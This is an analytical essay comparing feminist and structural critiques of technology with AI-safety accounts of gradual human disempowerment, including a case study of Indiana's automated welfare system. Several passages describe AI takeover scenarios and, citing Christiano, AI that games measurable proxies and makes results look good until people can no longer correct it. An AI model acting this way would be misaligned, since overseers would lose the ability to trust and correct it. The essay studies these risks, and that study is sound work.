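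Haraway's manifesto predicted that many jobs would take on the insecurity that had long been typical of women's work, whether men or women did them. Wajcman's evidence on people who worked from home by computer tests part of this prediction. Clerical workers, most of them women, were typically on piece rates, earned substantially less than comparable office staff, and had no sick pay or job security. Male professionals, such as programmers, mostly earned more by working at home. The technology left the clerical workers insecure but gave professionals with scarce skills more freedom, which fits the claim about renewing a hierarchy better than it fits Haraway's broader forecast.

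The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave a more systematic account of power in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990). Her "matrix of domination" is the way a society organises intersecting oppressions, such as those of race, class and gender, and it has four domains. The structural domain consists of the laws and large institutions that organise oppression. In the disciplinary domain, bureaucracies manage it through rules and surveillance. The hegemonic domain contains the ideas that make oppression seem justified, and the interpersonal domain is where people experience it in daily life.

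Software that ranks job applicants can involve all four domains of the matrix. Employment law and past hiring determine who has had which jobs (structural), and the ranking applies a routine to every applicant (disciplinary). Stereotypes affect whom employers consider promising (hegemonic), and a particular woman doesn't get an interview (interpersonal). The matrix is useful here because a repair in one domain may leave the others unchanged, as when an engineer corrects the ranking but the stereotypes and the law remain. On its own, though, the matrix is closer to a classification than a mechanism, since it doesn't specify which domains affect which, or in what order.

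Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein applied the matrix of domination to data science in *Data Feminism* (2020). One of their examples is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate in any of the three was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Developers had been testing such systems mostly on lighter-skinned faces, so the errors were easy to miss. D'Ignazio and Klein did not think better data would be enough, because a system that recognises everyone equally well can still help the police watch some groups more than others. Virginia Eubanks raised a similar concern about the effects of automated welfare decisions on the poor.

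Klein and D'Ignazio restated their principles for AI research in *Data Feminism for AI* (2024). The original seven include examining power, challenging it, and making labour visible, which in AI means recognising the work of people who label data as well as that of engineers. They proposed two more, on environmental impact and consent. Consent matters for models trained on writing and pictures without asking the people who made them. Researchers can use these principles to decide what to examine and what to aim for, but not to measure how much power an AI system has moved from one group to another.

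In *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence*, Schelenz (2025) examines how well this tradition works for criticising AI. She sees its main benefit as directing attention to groups and institutions, whereas much work on AI ethics focuses on individual behaviour. She argues that search engines and chatbots spread derogatory stereotypes of Black women on a large scale, and cites research in which automated systems gave lower rankings to job applicants whom people perceived as Black and female.

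Schelenz acknowledges that Black feminist writers have concentrated on race, gender and class, and have paid less attention to religion, language and wealth. This gap matters for one of her own cases, a chatbot for Afghan refugee women settling in Germany, who may face obstacles because of their language as well as their gender. She also notes that describing a group's experience can make its members seem more alike than they are. Critics often have to work within the institutions they criticise, so she recommends small practical improvements alongside attempts to change the whole system. Her article is a conceptual analysis using a method she calls subjective at times, so it adds little new evidence about how often AI systems cause these harms.

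### Can technology be taken over and remade?

Feminists who agree that technology has helped to keep women subordinate have disagreed about whether the technology itself is at fault. In 1970, Shulamith Firestone hoped that new birth technology would free women from the burden of biological motherhood. By the 1980s, many feminists were much more suspicious of technology. Ecofeminists held that women were closer to nature, and that men had built machines to dominate nature as they dominated women. Weapons were their clearest example, and peace campaigners adopted the slogan "Take the Toys from the Boys". On this view, putting women in charge of the same machines would change little, and women needed a different technology based on their own values.

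Wajcman thought this argument had one strength. The ecofeminists asked what was wrong with engineering, whereas equal-opportunity campaigners had tended to ask why women stayed out of it, as though the problem lay with women. But she rejected the ecofeminists' idea that women are naturally nurturing and peaceful. She argued that women had come to be associated with care because the division of labour had largely confined them to the home and family. Treating those values as part of women's nature would give people a reason to keep the hierarchy that had produced them.

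Haraway was even less willing to look for innocence in nature. She ended her manifesto by saying she would "rather be a cyborg than a goddess". Her cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, was a product of the military and capitalism, but she thought it could be disloyal to both. Wajcman (2007), in *From Women and Technology to Gendered Technoscience*, was warier of such hope. She thought feminists had moved from deep pessimism about technology's inherent masculinity to unwarranted optimism in the 1990s.

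The history of typesetting supports the view that technology can be remade. The same electronics could run either keyboard, and the choice affected which workers had the advantage, so the technology was not wholly patriarchal. But a better design may not be enough. In the 1970s and 1980s, women's training schemes tried to break men's monopoly of the building trades, engineering and information technology. The schemes were small, and women responded tentatively. Cockburn asked whether some women were actively resisting. Wajcman thought their reluctance made sense, because women who entered these trades had to join a workplace culture that treated technical competence and femininity as incompatible.

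## How do gradual disempowerment accounts say humans lose influence?

The English cotton spinners kept their jobs after the self-acting mule arrived because mill owners still needed them to manage the spinners' assistants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if owners, governments and audiences no longer needed people for anything, people would lose their influence over society even if no AI system tried to seize it.

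### Six claims

The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned with their wishes in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy (explicit alignment). The systems also depend on human work and thought, which limits how far they can stray from human needs (implicit alignment).
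3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of alignment will weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, humans will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe.

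Implicit alignment is the idea that institutions that depend on people have reason to treat them well. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, said in an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that wants a strong army and a rich economy has to keep its people healthy and educated, whether or not its leaders care about them. Workers can also strike, or refuse to carry out a cruel order.

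The two kinds of alignment support each other. A government has more reason to respect an election result if the voters could also bring the country to a halt. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect deliberate steering to weaken as well, even if nobody abolishes elections.

Most of the argument rests on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people. This claim is hard to test because nobody has seen a modern society that could run without human labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that the lack of an example makes the importance of this implicit alignment easy to miss.

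Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) later made the same argument in *Position*, a paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave it a blunter title, in which humanity "faces existential risk" from gradual disempowerment, but in the abstract they claim only that the process could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues point out that pay for human labour makes up about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. We can't add these shares together, because one divides GDP by who earns the money and the other by who spends it. Both reflect companies' dependence on people, since companies have to attract workers and make things that households want and can afford.

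AI could cut both ties. If AI systems did the work, companies would pay less in wages. Wages fund much of what households spend, so companies would also have less reason to make things for households. More of the economy might then consist of companies selling to one another or to governments.

A manager who foresees this may still have to accept it. If rivals use AI that is faster and cheaper, a company that keeps its human staff will lose customers. A company can run as many copies of a working AI system as it can pay for computers to run them on, whereas a new engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Payroll taxes and laws on working hours make people even more expensive to employ. Expectations could speed up the change. If students and employers expect AI to do a job soon, they will stop investing in the skills for it, and people will become less competitive before the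 AI is good enough to replace them.

Earlier machines also replaced workers, who mostly found other things to do. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives two reasons this might happen again. Automation can raise productivity and so increase demand for the tasks that machines can't yet do, and it can create new tasks, as computers created the need for IT support. These effects protect wages only while people remain better or cheaper at something. The disempowerment argument therefore depends on AI being able to replace nearly all human labour at a competitive price, including in the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take.

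Even then, people might not become poor. Suppose the economy grew a hundredfold while the human share of income fell to 5 per cent. People would have five times as much income but very little say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that relative disempowerment might last a long time and feel pleasant. Services would become cheap, and people might live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. He expects the danger to come when that economy has doubled so many times that land, energy or another basic resource becomes scarce. A family's acre of land could then support a great deal of computation instead, perhaps enough to run millions of virtual beings who seemed more deserving, and others might come to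 see the family as selfish for keeping it.

This story does not adequately support the step from relative to absolute disempowerment. Keeping people alive would cost a tiny fraction of such an economy's output, and Duvenaud accepts that people might go on collecting a small rent forever. He argues that they would be very vulnerable because they would depend on a system that no longer needed them.

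### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues say that culture evolves because people copy some beliefs, stories and customs more than others. Until now, every idea has needed people to remember it and pass it on. Beliefs that left people unable to work or raise children tended to disappear along with them, so cultures have mostly remained compatible with people staying alive and productive.

AI systems can already write, recommend and discuss stories. If they made and passed on most culture, harmful ideas could spread without depending on healthy people to pass them on. AI systems might also develop ideas mainly by communicating with each other, in forms that few people could follow.

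AI culture would be hard to refuse because each small choice to use it is attractive. An AI system can write a song to suit one listener, and an AI companion is available at any hour and never gets bored. Musicians who avoid AI tools also have to compete with others who produce much more. Listeners choose individual songs but never get the chance to choose what kind of culture society should have.

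*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online about the paper, praises the point about cultural evolution but doubts the conclusion. It argues that people would still control the demand for culture as long as they had most of the money. Those who chose AI products that helped them flourish would visibly do better than those who let AI exploit their weaknesses, and others would copy them. This reply is reasonable where the harm shows quickly. It is less convincing about harms that take decades to appear, or that affect everybody at once and so leave nobody better off to copy. It also assumes that people keep their wealth, so the cultural argument depends heavily on the economic one.

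### The state

Rulers have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could weaken each of these constraints. A government could tax the profits of AI companies instead of wages, use AI for administration, and police the population with automated surveillance and weapons.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other natural resources, to show what might follow. Rentier states have less need to tax their citizens, and so less reason to bargain with them over how to govern. They can buy off some opponents and repress others. Many oil-rich states are undemocratic, and some researchers think oil income has also held back women's position there.

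Oil states are the closest these accounts come to real evidence of a state that needs its people less. But the effect of oil seems to depend on the kind of government a country had before. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one. Oil states also still need people to run their ministries and armies, so we can't learn from their history what happens when a government hardly needs anybody.

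Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks democracy spread because it helped countries compete, since educated citizens who could vote fought better and produced more. He expects that advantage to disappear once AI does the producing and the fighting.

Duvenaud also expects democratic governments to find protest harder to tolerate. They can put up with people blocking roads today because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had unlimited free time, he argued, the state could not survive protest on that scale and would restrict it. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing political power just when they had more time and better tools for using it. Duvenaud agreed, and said that their effectiveness as activists would provoke the crackdown.

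Voters might elect politicians who promised to protect human jobs or keep humans in charge. Duvenaud thinks these politicians would find no workable policies, because a country that slowed automation would fall behind its rivals. Politicians would also rely more and more on AI for advice, and voters might be pleased at first, because politicians who used it would do their jobs better.

### How a loss in one system spreads to the others

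People usually protect themselves from failures in one part of society by using another. When companies treat workers badly, voters demand new laws. When a government abuses its power, journalists expose it and businesses can move their money abroad. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken these protections all at once. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of their profits on lobbying for lighter regulation and on persuading the public that replacing workers is good. Fewer rules and a friendlier public would let them automate further, which would give them more money to spend on influence.

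Repairing one system can also put too much strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a universal basic income. This solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but people who once had wages, savings and the option of changing employers now depend on the government for all their income. Because the government no longer depends on them, it has also lost one of its main reasons to keep serving them.

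Duvenaud also argued that such payments could set people against each other. When people produce their own wealth, one person's gain need not hurt another. If they all live on a fixed fund, they become like "a bunch of baby birds cheeping" for the same food. Each group has a reason to argue that others deserve less, and the government has to decide whose way of life to support. He admitted that the argument was not conclusive, because people could also jointly demand a larger fund.

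Problems don't always spread, either. Bales points out that one harm from AI could reduce others. For example, a dramatic accident could persuade governments to regulate AI more carefully. Kulveit and colleagues identify links through which a loss of influence could spread between systems, but they don't measure how strong those links are compared with the ones that would limit it. Without such measurements, their claim that the systems would fail together is only a plausible forecast.

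### Earlier and related accounts

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that it is much easier to train AI to pursue something developers can measure than something they care about. For example, they can train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes, but it may do this by discouraging people from reporting them. At first people notice such problems and fix the worst of them. As the systems become more capable, they also get better at making the results look good, until people can no longer tell what is happening or fix it.

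Christiano described this as humanity "going out with a whimper". He also described a more violent ending, in which some AI systems learn to seek influence because this gets good results in training, and then a war or natural disaster sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* treats Kulveit and colleagues' paper as expanding the quieter ending. In Christiano's account, the problem is that AI systems pursue the wrong goals. But Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, because the operator would be a company or government under pressure to compete.

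*TASRA*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's (2023) classification of large-scale AI risks, includes a story about a "production web". Companies buy software to help managers make decisions, and the managers discover that it can do almost their whole job. Highly automated companies find it easiest to do business with each other, and soon trade mostly among themselves. Output rises quickly, but nobody understands the web well enough to say whether it is good for people. By the time people are sure it is not, they depend on it too much to shut it down. The companies eventually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air.

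The production web is easier to picture than Kulveit and colleagues' argument because we can follow it from a single software purchase to the end. But it deals mostly with companies and leaves unclear why governments don't intervene. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain this by arguing that governments and public opinion would be changing at the same time.

Kasirzadeh describes a different process, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken a society until a further event brings it down. She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of global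 wealth. Faked images and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible.

An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people who no longer trust their governments or each other begin to riot. Countries are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

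Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to recover, since most economies were growing again within about a year.

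Bales describes a polycrisis, a set of crises that make each other worse, and presents his account as complementary to Kasirzadeh's. He breaks it into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will do much more damage together than separately, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. He aims to show only that each claim is plausible enough to investigate.

He attributes much of the interaction to society losing its capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens governments. Frequent cyberattacks can use up the money and attention needed for other problems, and disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what those problems are. The people with the most power to act may have less reason to do so than everyone else, because they are rich enough to pay for private hospitals and gated communities.

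Bales sees three ways this could end in catastrophe. A few people or countries might gain lasting control over everyone else, or AI systems might seize power from a society too weak to stop them. The third possibility, which he calls systemic control loss, resembles gradual disempowerment. Groups that don't delegate to AI fall behind those that do, until AI makes the central decisions and "no human hand holds the wheel". He cites Christiano, Critch and Russell, Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues together in support of it, but their accounts differ more than this suggests. Kasirzadeh's catastrophe leaves a ruined civilisation, whereas the production web still works perfectly when people can no longer survive alongside it.

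### Would well-aligned AI advisers warn people in time?

Some AI safety researchers accept that people will delegate nearly all work to AI but don't think this would make people lose control. In the discussion beneath Kulveit and colleagues' LessWrong post, one commenter supposed that developers had learned, at little extra cost, to make each AI system do what its own designer intends. The commenter argued that people could then ask their AI what would happen under a particular form of government, and would choose a different one if the AI predicted that humans would lose all their power.

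Christiano had made a similar argument about companies. As another commenter summarised it, if every company were aligned with its shareholders, the aligned chief executives would see that events were heading somewhere bad for humans and coordinate to avoid it.

One of the paper's authors called this a good objection that the paper had not directly addressed, but replied that knowing about a race doesn't end it. A government might be told that putting AI in charge of its army is dangerous, and still do it because a rival is about to. The author thinks the main question is how hard it is to coordinate. If it is very hard, people might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

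The commenter who summarised Christiano's argument doubted that people would ask for the right advice. An AI that satisfies people's wishes won't necessarily make them wiser, since some would rather not question their beliefs or upset their colleagues. Suppose that, early in a pandemic, half the officials in a government ask their AIs how to make testing legal, and the other half ask how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment. Testing may remain illegal even if each AI serves its official faithfully.

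The advisers also might not serve the people they advise. The authors argue that companies and governments, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI. One contributor imagined a citizen whose AI politely confirms that humans are losing power and that the government needs massive reform. The AI then says it can't help with the reform because that would be against the law, and offers some mental health advice instead.

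These replies work well where people would have to act together, but the critic assumed only that people are selfish. Shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their own power, so each has a reason to seek good advice and follow it, whatever the others do. The critic also pointed out that corruption and failed cooperation usually waste resources or transfer them between people, not to anything non-human.

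One author answered that this overestimates how freely powerful people can act even now. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they lead, and come to believe sincerely in what those institutions require. Another participant thought a leader who waited hours or weeks for human decisions would lose to one who let AI decide at once, and called such waiting "organizational suicide". That may be true of routine business, but a board that delegates every daily decision can still take time to consider whether it is about to lose control of the company. The objection therefore gives good grounds for thinking that some people in powerful positions would keep their power, but much weaker grounds for thinking that everyone else would keep their influence.

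### Would the owners of capital keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that even if nobody earned a wage, some people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to little more than the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. Owners wouldn't have to understand the economy, since they could let an AI invest for them, much as people today hold shares in companies they know little about.

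Duvenaud answered the same objection from Wiblin with examples from history. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see what the new manufacturers were doing. Yet they mostly did not share in the giant new source of wealth that emerged. Kings, who had once owned everything, ended up as figureheads.

The comparison with the aristocracy shows that owning the old source of wealth doesn't guarantee a stake in the new one. But today's investors can own part of the new source by buying shares in AI companies. The example of the kings is closer to what Duvenaud fears, because a king can keep his title after losing his power. In both cases, though, the winners were other people. Manufacturers and parliaments had their own ambitions and could take power for themselves. If AI systems simply carry out their owners' instructions,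 Duvenaud would need to explain what would take power as the manufacturers and parliaments did.

Humans could lose influence if AI systems acquire rights, including the right to own property. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter listed several conditions that would make complete disempowerment unlikely, and one of the paper's authors replied that he expected the condition about AI rights to fail first. The commenter still wanted a story, however simplified, in which every step was plausible and power ended up with AI rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

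*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible scenario in which about twenty leading AI companies compete and hundreds more adapt their products. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are imperfectly aligned and spend some resources on worthless aims of their own. Companies that tolerate this do better than those that don't. People start to believe that AI deserves to pursue its own goals, or that what happens in twenty years doesn't matter, because these beliefs make them more comfortable with what they are doing. Customers come to prefer AI that plays down the problem. Careful investors keep their wealth for a while, but they are a shrinking minority, and the human share of resources keeps falling.

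The author found this more convincing than expected, but it depends on AI being somewhat misaligned. After a couple of days' work, the author guessed that if researchers had solved misalignment, the disempowerment of all humans would be about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls the loss of human control the baseline outcome, even if AI is aligned with its users and developers.

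Duvenaud gives a 70 to 80 per cent probability that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. But in the future he considers most likely, gradual disempowerment is only partly complete when people fail to align some AI system or a much faster takeover happens.

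## Where do the two explanations agree and differ?

The two explanations differ greatly in scale. Cockburn studied a single trade, while Duvenaud forecasts what will happen to humanity by 2100. The table compares the two explanations on seven points. Its middle column presents the view of Winner and the feminist scholars rather than Ellul's, which is in some ways closer to the AI safety researchers' view.

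| | Structural critique | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the process | Owners, employers and officials pursue their interests in an unequal society, and large systems have requirements of their own | Companies, governments and individuals compete, and those that delegate to AI do better |
| What people lose | Discretion, skill, income, time and ways to contest decisions | The ability to command resources or influence outcomes |
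| Who loses | Groups that already have less power | Nearly everyone, eventually including most owners and rulers |
| Who gains | Whoever owns, plans or controls the system | Early adopters for a while, and later perhaps no human at all |
| What makes it hard to reverse | Money already spent, habit, and beneficiaries who defend the arrangement | Rivals overtake anyone who stops, and institutions no longer need people |
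| Starting point | A society that is already unjust | Economies, states and cultures that mostly give people what they want |
| Where it ends | The old inequality continues in a new form, and people can still fight it | Humans permanently lose their influence and may die out |

### Harm without a plot

Writers on both sides say the outcome does not require bad intentions, but Winner was referring to malicious people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are referring to a "deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". Neither side claims that people never mean harm. Winner describes how McCormick set out to break a union, and Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes.

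Both explanations also hold that each step can make sense to the person who takes it, but they differ on whether that person eventually loses by it. In the structural critiques, a large tomato grower who bought a harvester gained, while farm workers and small growers were harmed by a decision in which they had no say. In gradual disempowerment, a company that replaces its staff with AI also gains at first, but its managers and shareholders may later lose control too. The shareholders would therefore have a reason to heed a warning, provided they could get rival companies to stop as well, whereas the large grower had none.

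The two explanations are most similar when they describe means displacing ends. Winner's reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to the means available, resembles Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI may pursue the wrong rewards more effectively than people do. But Winner describes people's wants changing, whereas in most of *Gradual Disempowerment* people want the same things as before and stop getting them.

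Culture is the exception. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it shapes what people want. This is a problem for their definition of alignment as satisfying human wants, because a system could meet it by leading people to want whatever it supplied. They reply that we can still study how different cultures affect human welfare. That is reasonable, but it means judging a culture by something other than its members' satisfaction.

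### Competition or the interests of a ruling group?

In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio trace much of the harm from AI to capitalism, which they think depends on racial, gender and other hierarchies that let a few people profit from the labour of many. One of their examples is software that landlords use to screen tenants through eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. Tenants have no comparable way to find out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs, and the landlords are not losing control of anything.

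For Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, competition puts the people in charge under pressure too. Both explanations could be true of the same event. Competition might explain why a company cuts its costs, and existing inequality might explain whose job it cuts. But the explanations lead to different predictions about when the process would stop. If a ruling group automates because it benefits, it should change course once automation threatens its own position. If competition is the cause, the group may carry on despite seeing the threat, because whoever stops first would fall behind competitors. Earlier automation was rarely a test of this, since the people who ordered it usually kept their positions.

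The two sides also disagree about how well society works now. Kulveit and colleagues call today's economies, states and cultures "fairly aligned" with what people want, though they point out that such systems have taken people's property, revoked their rights and driven them to genocide. Klein and D'Ignazio start from the view that society gives some groups unearned advantages because people from those groups designed its systems.

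This disagreement affects what would count as success. Someone who thinks society mostly works will want to preserve the influence people have today, but a critic who thinks it is unjust will object that this also preserves the injustice. "Fairly aligned" is also a judgement about people in general, so it could be true of a country whose institutions serve most people well and treat a poor minority badly.

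### Indiana automates its welfare offices

In 2006 Indiana began to automate its decisions about who could receive welfare benefits. In *Automating Inequality*, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2018) describes this from the perspective of applicants and caseworkers. The state and its main contractor, IBM, also spent nine years suing each other, which left a detailed record of what officials and managers did.

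Mitch Daniels, elected governor in 2004, called Indiana's welfare system the worst in America and blamed it for errors, fraud and poor service. Analysts had found that it made the people most in need of help take more than two million unnecessary trips a year, according to Chief Judge Vaidik's 2014 appeal court opinion in *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp*.

On 27 December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. People would apply online or by telephone for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, without needing to meet a caseworker. A central operation would replace the county offices in deciding who was eligible. Writing for the state's supreme court in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, Justice David (2016) recorded that problems appeared as soon as IBM introduced the system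 in twelve pilot counties. The state expanded it anyway, eventually to 59 of its 92 counties.

Eubanks told NPR that the state had replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres. In *Want to Cut Welfare?*, an article in The Nation, she writes that caseworkers had been responsible for particular families, but that under the new system a computer queued tasks for whoever was free, and nobody saw a family's whole situation. "It's all piecework now," said Fred Gilbert, a retired caseworker. The new system fits Franklin's description of a prescriptive technology.

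Applicants had to fax their documents to a processing centre in Marion. So many papers disappeared there that welfare advocates called it "the black hole in Marion". Staff refused the application if a page was missing or too dark to read. They could also refuse people for "failure to cooperate", and Eubanks (2013), in *caseworkers vs computers*, says they used this reason to clear backlogs. It could apply to anyone who missed a scheduled call, even one that came hours or days late, or who hung up after 50 minutes on hold.

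People who were ill or disabled had particular difficulty. Sheila Perdue could not complete a telephone interview because she was deaf, and the state refused her food stamps and Medicaid. An eighty-year-old woman lost her Medicaid when she did not call a hotline while in hospital with heart failure. Christina King, a working mother of three with diabetes, also lost her Medicaid and went without insulin for seven months.

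Eubanks reports that by 2009 more than a million residents had lost benefits or failed to get them, 54 per cent more than in the previous three years. Her publisher, Macmillan, describes the million in *Automating Inequality* as applications rather than residents, and one person can apply several times. Eubanks's earlier figure, from 2013, was 700,000.

The 54 per cent rise is more informative than the total of a million, because every welfare system refuses some applicants. If the total is right, the rise means about 350,000 more refusals. But applications also rose steeply during the recession. Eubanks herself wrote in 2013 that they more than doubled, so the share of applicants refused may not have risen.

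Better evidence of harm comes from Delaware County, in the pilot area. By February 2008, the number of households receiving food stamps there had fallen by more than 7 per cent, while requests for food assistance across Indiana had risen by 4 per cent. Privacy International's *Review of Automating Inequality* says that the system tripled the state's error rate in denying benefits to eligible people. An increase in applications alone would not raise that rate.

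### How the contract came to an end

In May 2008 a local official in Muncie, Indiana, organised a public meeting at which dozens of people on benefits testified to an audience of 500. Their complaints reached the federal government and state legislators, who considered a bill to put a caseworker in every township office. In March 2009 the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, and that summer federal officials told Indiana that it was breaking federal rules.

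In September the state adopted Plan B, a hybrid system in which local offices would again decide who was eligible and staff would see more applicants in person. IBM and the state could not agree on a price for the change, and on 15 October the state gave notice that it would end the contract in December. Daniels called the original plan a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice".

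IBM blamed the recession, severe floods in 2008 and a surge of applications to a new state health plan. It also argued that the state had designed the system and later turned against it. The trial judge, quoted in Law360 (2012), thought both parties were at fault and wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case", but ruled that the state had not proved a serious enough breach. The supreme court overturned that ruling in 2016.

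In *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*, Justice David (2019) explained that the final award to the state was $128 million, less about $50 million that it owed IBM for equipment and for taking over IBM's subcontracts. The courts were deciding whether IBM had broken its contract, so their rulings are good evidence about late decisions and poor service, but much weaker evidence about why the state wanted automation.

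### Why poor families?

Kulveit and colleagues say little about why a government would automate one service before another, but Eubanks offers an explanation. According to the Milwaukee Independent's summary of her argument, the United States has always used its newest technology to investigate and discipline the poor, which hides poverty from the middle class and makes it easier to decide which families will go without food.

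Indiana's politics fit this well. In the ten years after the 1996 national welfare reform, the state's welfare caseload fell by only 6 per cent, against 58 per cent nationally, so an official who wanted fewer people on welfare had reason to be impatient. The governor's supporters also emphasized fraud. According to Eubanks, the governor repeatedly cited a case in which two caseworkers had helped recipients cheat the government of about $8,000. By the state's own figures, only 5.3 per cent of food-stamp money was spent wrongly in 2005.

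Eubanks compares this with Social Security, the federal pension system, which automated its decisions successfully and which many people find easy to use. Social Security calculates what workers have earned through their contributions, while welfare offices have to check whether people are poor enough and often whether they are willing to work. Eubanks concludes that these conditions caused the trouble in Indiana. But adding up contributions is also easier for a computer than checking those conditions, so the comparison can't show how much of the trouble came from hostility to the poor and how much from the difficulty of the task.

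She goes further and asks whether the loss of benefits was "predictable—even intentional". There is good evidence that it was predictable, because Florida and Texas had already tried almost identical systems with similar results. The evidence that it was intentional is weaker. The contract's aims included accurate decisions and easier access, and the trial judge found that the new system had helped the state to serve more people. The cancellation also counts against intention, because a governor who mainly wanted to cut the rolls would have had reason to keep a system that could do so. The structural critique doesn't depend on intention. Officials could sincerely believe in efficiency and still choose poor families for the experiment, because those families could not go elsewhere for benefits and had little influence over the people who made the decision.

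A structural critic would also notice who took over the caseworkers' labour. The system was designed for applicants who could get online, but many could not, and they went to places such as Muncie's public library for help. The librarians received little or no pay or training for this work. When some of them lost their jobs to budget cuts, the library trained volunteers, who had to read out questions about strangers' mental health. Cowan found something similar when shops stopped delivering and housewives began driving to the shops instead. In both cases an organisation saved labour partly by passing the work to people it did not pay.

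### Why did the caseworkers matter?

Kulveit and colleagues better explain what the state lost when it removed its caseworkers. They argue that laws serve people partly because officials apply them with discretion. A review by EPIC describes Sophie Stipes, a six-year-old whose medical care cost up to $6,000 a month. The system stopped her benefits because her mother had not signed a new form that nobody had told her about. A caseworker who knew the family could have called them, but the new eligibility workers had no authority to act independently to help people get their claims verified.

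*Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests a reason for removing such officials that closely fits Indiana. Governments may prefer AI because it does not take bribes, build up its own power or challenge orders on grounds of conscience. The governor's office saw a caseworker who bent a rule for a family as a source of fraud, but the freedom to bend that rule also protected the family.

But discretion had not protected everyone. Eubanks writes that until the 1960s, white caseworkers used rules about a "suitable home" or a "man in the house" to keep Black families off welfare. On the structural critique, the caseworkers' judgement had served some people at the expense of others. Someone who knew only the safety account might miss this and conclude that bringing the caseworkers back would restore a system that served people. Kulveit and colleagues could accept the structural point, since they claim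 only that human officials keep institutions somewhat tied to human needs, but their argument doesn't identify which humans benefit.

The contract is also a small example of means displacing ends. Eubanks writes that it made call-centre response times a key measure of performance and left out the accuracy of decisions. The court record shows that the contract did include penalties for inaccurate decisions, but they would apply only once the system was running in every county, which never happened. IBM did pay penalties for missing its targets on speed. A quick refusal could therefore score better on the measures in force than a slow, correct decision. Christiano's account of AI that learns to pursue what people can measure starts from the same problem, which arose in Indiana without AI.

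Competition is central to Kulveit and colleagues' explanation, but it is hard to find in Indiana. The state was not at risk of falling behind others that processed food stamps faster, and the failures in Florida and Texas should have discouraged imitation. IBM had competed for the contract, and its managers had a commercial reason to keep going, but the state chose the design. Indiana also only partly tests that explanation, because people still conducted the interviews. The state had mainly divided up the work and stopped workers from using their judgement.

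### What does the reversal show?

Nearly everyone who helped end the contract was outside the automated system. People on benefits could still describe what had happened to them, and a local official could still draw a crowd to a meeting. Legislators could write a bill, federal officials could threaten the state's standing, and the governor could admit a mistake without giving a competitor an advantage. The old arrangement was also easy to find because 33 counties had never switched.

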